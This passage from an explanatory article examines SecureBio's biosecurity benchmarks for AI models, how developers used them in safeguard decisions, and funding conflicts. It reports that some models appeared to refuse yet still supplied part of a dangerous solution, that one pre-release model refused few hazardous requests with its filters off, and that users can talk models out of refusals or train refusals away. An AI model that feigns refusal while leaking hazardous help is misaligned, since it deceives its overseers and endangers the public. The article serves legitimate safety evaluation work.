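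That obstacle may already be smaller. Participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. The best VCT score has since risen from about 44% to 61%. Later models have also achieved perfect scores on ABC-Bench's fragment-design task, which draws on some of the same knowledge as the DNA assembly that many participants failed at. The trial's models ran without safety filters, and its results probably understate what a novice could do with a current model run the same way. Today's public versions, however, usually have filters.

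Better scores on prepared questions do not necessarily mean equal improvement in laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because benchmarks that use images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

### Inferring risk from a score

A low benchmark score is reassuring because a model that can't answer expert questions has little expert advice to give. A high score removes that reassurance, but it doesn't show how much more a person could accomplish with the model's help. It is a good reason to add safeguards and run a study with people, though it doesn't help much in estimating the probability of an attack.

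The laboratory results count against the claim in AI Frontiers that widespread access to such models would raise the probability of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. They don't rule out a large effect over a whole project. If the 1.4-fold gain applied independently to each of three necessary stages, the chance of completing all three would almost triple. The trial found no such increase, but with nine finishers in total it could not have measured one precisely. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

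The results apply even less to trained scientists, who need less help, can recognise a bad answer and can ask a better question. SecureBio's testers thought these scientists might still benefit from a model that withholds practical detail. No published laboratory trial appears to have measured uplift among them.

Turner's 2026 review, which draws on hundreds of papers, is mainly about this gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. SecureBio doesn't claim to have closed it. Mueller and Donoughe called the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk "an open question" and made it a priority for 2026. Studies of people in laboratories are the most direct way to answer it, but they are slow and expensive, and ethics limits what they can test. Hong and colleagues, for example, published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session,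 and by April SecureBio was testing GPT-5.5.

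## How AI developers and policymakers used the results

Because laboratory trials are slow, AI companies choose safeguards mainly based on benchmarks, expert testing and short studies of people. SecureBio's tests appear in many system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's safety tests at release. But developers can report a score without explaining whether it affected their decisions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposed a standard under which they would disclose how each chemical or biological test informed those decisions. Two of its eight authors worked at SecureBio.

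### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. They make the model harder to steal and harder to use for developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company's modelling suggested a novice might be able to make something like COVID with the model's help. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out the risk, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 definitely needed them.

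The VCT had little to do with Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had set its threshold at the virologists' average of 22.1%. Opus 4 passed it, but so did the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Opus 4 without ASL-3. Anthropic called the test saturated, although the best models still got more than half the questions wrong. Scores on the test could therefore still measure progress, even though passing the threshold no longer did.

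Other tests did separate the two new models. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without AI. According to *Primers • Claude 4*, a summary of the system card, the group without AI scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Sonnet 4 raised scores to only 1.7 times the level without AI. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times, or 70%. The margin of error on Opus 4's score was 13 percentage points, so the true figure could easily have been above the threshold.

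SecureBio and the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science also helped Anthropic build two long virology tasks. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other, compared with 0.55 and 0.64 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic wrote that the Opus 4 results increased its concern, while Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold. The tasks were one of about ten inputs to the decision, but they are more likely to have influenced it than the much better-known VCT.

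Anthropic used another SecureBio test when considering the next level, ASL-4. The test covered unusual biological knowledge that might be useful for designing new agents. Opus 4 scored 0.45, compared with 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the new model was not much more capable, which counted against moving to ASL-4, but did not rely on the test because it had no human baseline or clear pass mark.

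In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI reviewed the tests that eight AI companies had published. They concluded that Anthropic's precaution was largely justified, even though the tests did not provide strong evidence that amateurs could make a bioweapon. Anthropic later applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.1 as well, again as a precaution, according to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*. Anthropic also used the VCT to explain the trend to the public, and its *Frontier Red Team* reports that Claude's score rose from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

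### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. In June 2025, two months after SecureBio published the VCT, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards because its models were approaching this level. It first applied the rating that July, to ChatGPT agent, and has since given it to all its flagship models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also applies the rating to the two cheaper models in that family.

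OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows most clearly how the VCT counts towards the rating. OpenAI used four tests, each with a threshold based on human experts. The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives a cautious upper limit on what the model knows.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
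| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The model passed three of the four, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. The VCT has an explicit threshold, but OpenAI also considers expert testing, outside assessments and earlier laboratory studies. It notes that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

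The VCT may soon become more important. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because models may have saturated them. The VCT would then be the only remaining test in the table that GPT-6 Astra passes.

Even so, a new VCT score is unlikely to change the rating. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with the virologists' 22.1%, then raised the threshold to 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. The leading models score about twice that. OpenAI still has to decide whether a model has reached the next level, "Critical", which covers helping experts develop new threats. None of the four tests it now uses for that level comes from SecureBio. In those tests, models have to predict experimental results, mostly unpublished ones, which is close to what Donoughe has proposed for models beyond expert level.

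OpenAI's cards also summarise SecureBio's pre-release assessments, in a separate section without thresholds. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, includes SecureBio's view that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". OpenAI had already said it would continue to treat its models as High, and the card does not link any particular safeguard to SecureBio's finding.

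### Google, Meta and xAI

Mueller and Donoughe write that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks in 2025. In June of that year, Ho and Berg had found no published biological testing from xAI, and they considered Google's and Meta's testing less thorough than Anthropic's.

xAI's risk framework of August 2025 lists the VCT among its measures of biological knowledge. But its main limit for release concerns how often a model answers restricted questions, which is a measure of refusals. A high VCT score alone would not stop a release, so xAI's use of the VCT is closer to reporting than to a threshold. No public decision by Google or Meta appears to have depended on a SecureBio score either.

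### Filtering the training data

Mueller and Donoughe report that in 2025 SecureBio also supplied datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics that were used directly in the design of several leading models. A developer can use such lists to find and remove documents before training, which is meant to keep a model from learning the material at all. This filtering matters most for open-weight models, because refusals only stop a model from sharing information it has learned, and users of open-weight models can train the refusals away.

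If this account is right, filtering is probably SecureBio's most direct influence on AI models, since it changes the model itself. But SecureBio is the only public source for the account. Mueller and Donoughe don't name the companies or give any measurements for their claim that filtering reduces dangerous abilities and preserves useful ones. The rise in VCT scores doesn't settle whether filtering works, because a model could lose the hazardous virology that the test leaves out and still do well. Filtering also can't stop a model with internet access from looking up the information removed from its training data.

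### GPT-6.2 Astra, from first access to release

GPT-6.2 Astra is the best-documented case of a developer changing a model after a SecureBio finding. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on October 26, 2026, and SecureBio sent preliminary findings on October 30. It had tested a version with OpenAI's outer biological filters switched off, leaving only the refusals trained into the model. That version refused 2.1% of one class of dangerous request, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and the one without outer filters refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

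The versions with production safeguards refused these requests throughout, so the problem would not have affected ordinary users of the finished product. SecureBio argues that the trained refusals still matter because a determined user might get around the outer filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers.

It is less certain that SecureBio's report caused the change, since OpenAI could have noticed the same problem itself. But OpenAI responded quickly to a specific finding, so SecureBio probably at least contributed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation that it adjusted the refusals of both new models after the models became easier to talk out of refusing. This may or may not be the same correction. There is no sign that the finding delayed the release, and OpenAI rated the model High, as it had its predecessors.

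SecureBio was one of several outside testers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory project run by Sequitur Research and an exercise in which two pandemic scientists tried to get ideas for new threats from a version of the model without biological safeguards. The two scientists found the model weak at combining known biology into new threats, which SecureBio's knowledge tests would not have shown.

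### Who pays the evaluator

AI developers often pay for these assessments. SecureBio says it asks some companies to cover its costs, does other assessments without payment, and discloses in each public report whether it was paid. OpenAI paid for the GPT-5.5 assessment. Developers also license SecureBio's tests, and several helped finance the fund that supported the VCT.

Under SecureBio's rules, payment may not depend on the results, and SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis. It publishes its own report or statement where disclosure is appropriate. Developers see the report in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed because it is unfavourable. They may not train on the tests, and SecureBio keeps some questions private to check whether a model has been trained on the others.

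SecureBio's right to publish separately made a difference with GPT-5.5. Its own report describes one of its main concerns, that the model sometimes appeared to refuse but still supplied part of a solution. OpenAI's summary of the assessment in the system card mentions "blind spots on dual-use topics" but omits these apparent refusals.

In August 2026 SecureBio announced a further financial tie, a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to SecureBio Detection, almost twice the known total from Open Philanthropy. The foundation's endowment is a stake in OpenAI of about 25%, and its board is nearly identical to OpenAI's. The grant doesn't pay for AI testing, and SecureBio's two divisions have separate leadership, budgets and deliverables. Neither OpenAI nor the foundation has formal control over what SecureBio publishes about AI models.

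Jeff Kaufman, who leads the detection work, has acknowledged that despite these rules, the AI team still has an incentive to soften its criticism of OpenAI to help Detection win more money from the foundation. He thinks direct payment for assessments is a closer tie than the grant, because no division separates the evaluators from that money. He worries less about an explicit demand than about assessments gradually becoming more generous, and he has the same concern about donations from Anthropic employees. He has said he would resign if necessary to stop anyone from using Detection's funding to pressure the AI team.

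Kaufman thinks the best evidence of SecureBio's independence is that it published its criticisms of GPT-5.5 while its AI leaders knew the grant was pending. This is good evidence that nobody suppressed an important finding, but weaker evidence against gradual drift, which would show up in the wording of many reports and be hard to detect in one.

The rules also can't guarantee access. OpenAI decides whether to invite SecureBio and how long it can test, and for GPT-5.5 it allowed about a week. An evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with a company, even without being paid by it. SecureBio promises to disclose when its access was inadequate, but only a legal requirement could make a reluctant developer provide more.

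Kaufman also worries about the grant's effect on OpenAI. Better outbreak detection could make the company more comfortable with risk, though he expects this effect to be small because earlier detection would not prevent most of the harm from an attack. His largest concern about the grant is that OpenAI could point to it when critics ask for stronger safeguards.

### Governments

According to Mueller and Donoughe, speakers referred to the VCT throughout a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on AI and biology. SecureBio also briefed national security officials and an advisory committee on US export controls in 2025. These contacts show that policymakers heard about the results, but not that the results changed any decisions.

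SecureBio's government contracts are better evidence of demand. It won a research contract from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models, and a share of an EU AI Office contract for biological tests. Mueller and Donoughe don't give the value of either. The AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so work under its contract could eventually contribute to a legally binding decision. Working with other parts of the US government, CAISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release and found no broad increase in biological abilities relevant to national security compared with a version of GPT-5 that refused few requests. OpenAI doesn't state in its card whether CAISI used any of SecureBio's tests.

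The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, discusses o3's result on the VCT. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend particular policies. The result's inclusion shows that it has become part of the standard evidence on AI and biology. There is no clear example of a 2026 bill or regulation that cites or depends on SecureBio's tests.

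So far, most of the documented effects on decisions have been within companies. Because this use is voluntary, a developer that adopts a threshold can later raise it, as OpenAI did, or stop using the test.

### One funder behind the research and the advice

Some critics object that Open Philanthropy funded both research on AI risk and people who advised the government about it. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. That December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI the same year it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy.

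Critics told Politico that this network drew attention from existing harms, such as biased algorithms, to speculative catastrophes. They also argued that licensing rules would favour large AI companies. Moskovitz, whose foundation provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, had invested early in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that Horizon was independent and that the fellowships were meant to give government more technical expertise, not to promote a particular policy.

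These reports appeared before the VCT existed, but the objection applies to it too. A policymaker might find the same warning in a fellow's advice, a think tank's report and a benchmark's results, and count them as three independent sources. Ho and Berg, for instance, judged the VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than two other common benchmarks. Their employer, Epoch AI, had also received money from Open Philanthropy, and they thanked Donoughe and Götting for comments on the article. Their reasons may well be right, but their endorsement isn't fully independent of SecureBio or its funder.

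The scores are easier to check. OpenAI ran the VCT on GPT-6 Astra itself, and its results imply a score of about 60%, excluding refused questions. OpenAI reports that SecureBio scored a pre-release version at 57.8%. OpenAI has no obvious reason to exaggerate, because a high score supports a rating that obliges it to maintain costly safeguards. A critic could argue that OpenAI might still want to publicise a high score, because large companies benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, but that motive wouldn't let SecureBio produce a high score on a test OpenAI runs.

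Shared funding matters more for judgements that can't be checked by rerunning a test, such as which risks deserve a benchmark and what governments should do about a high score. For example, SecureBio argues that permissive open-weight models undermine the safeguards on closed ones. This argument could support restrictions on open-weight models, which would affect many researchers and companies uninvolved in SecureBio's work. Governments would have good reason to seek advice on this issue from people who are not paid by Open Philanthropy or the AI companies.
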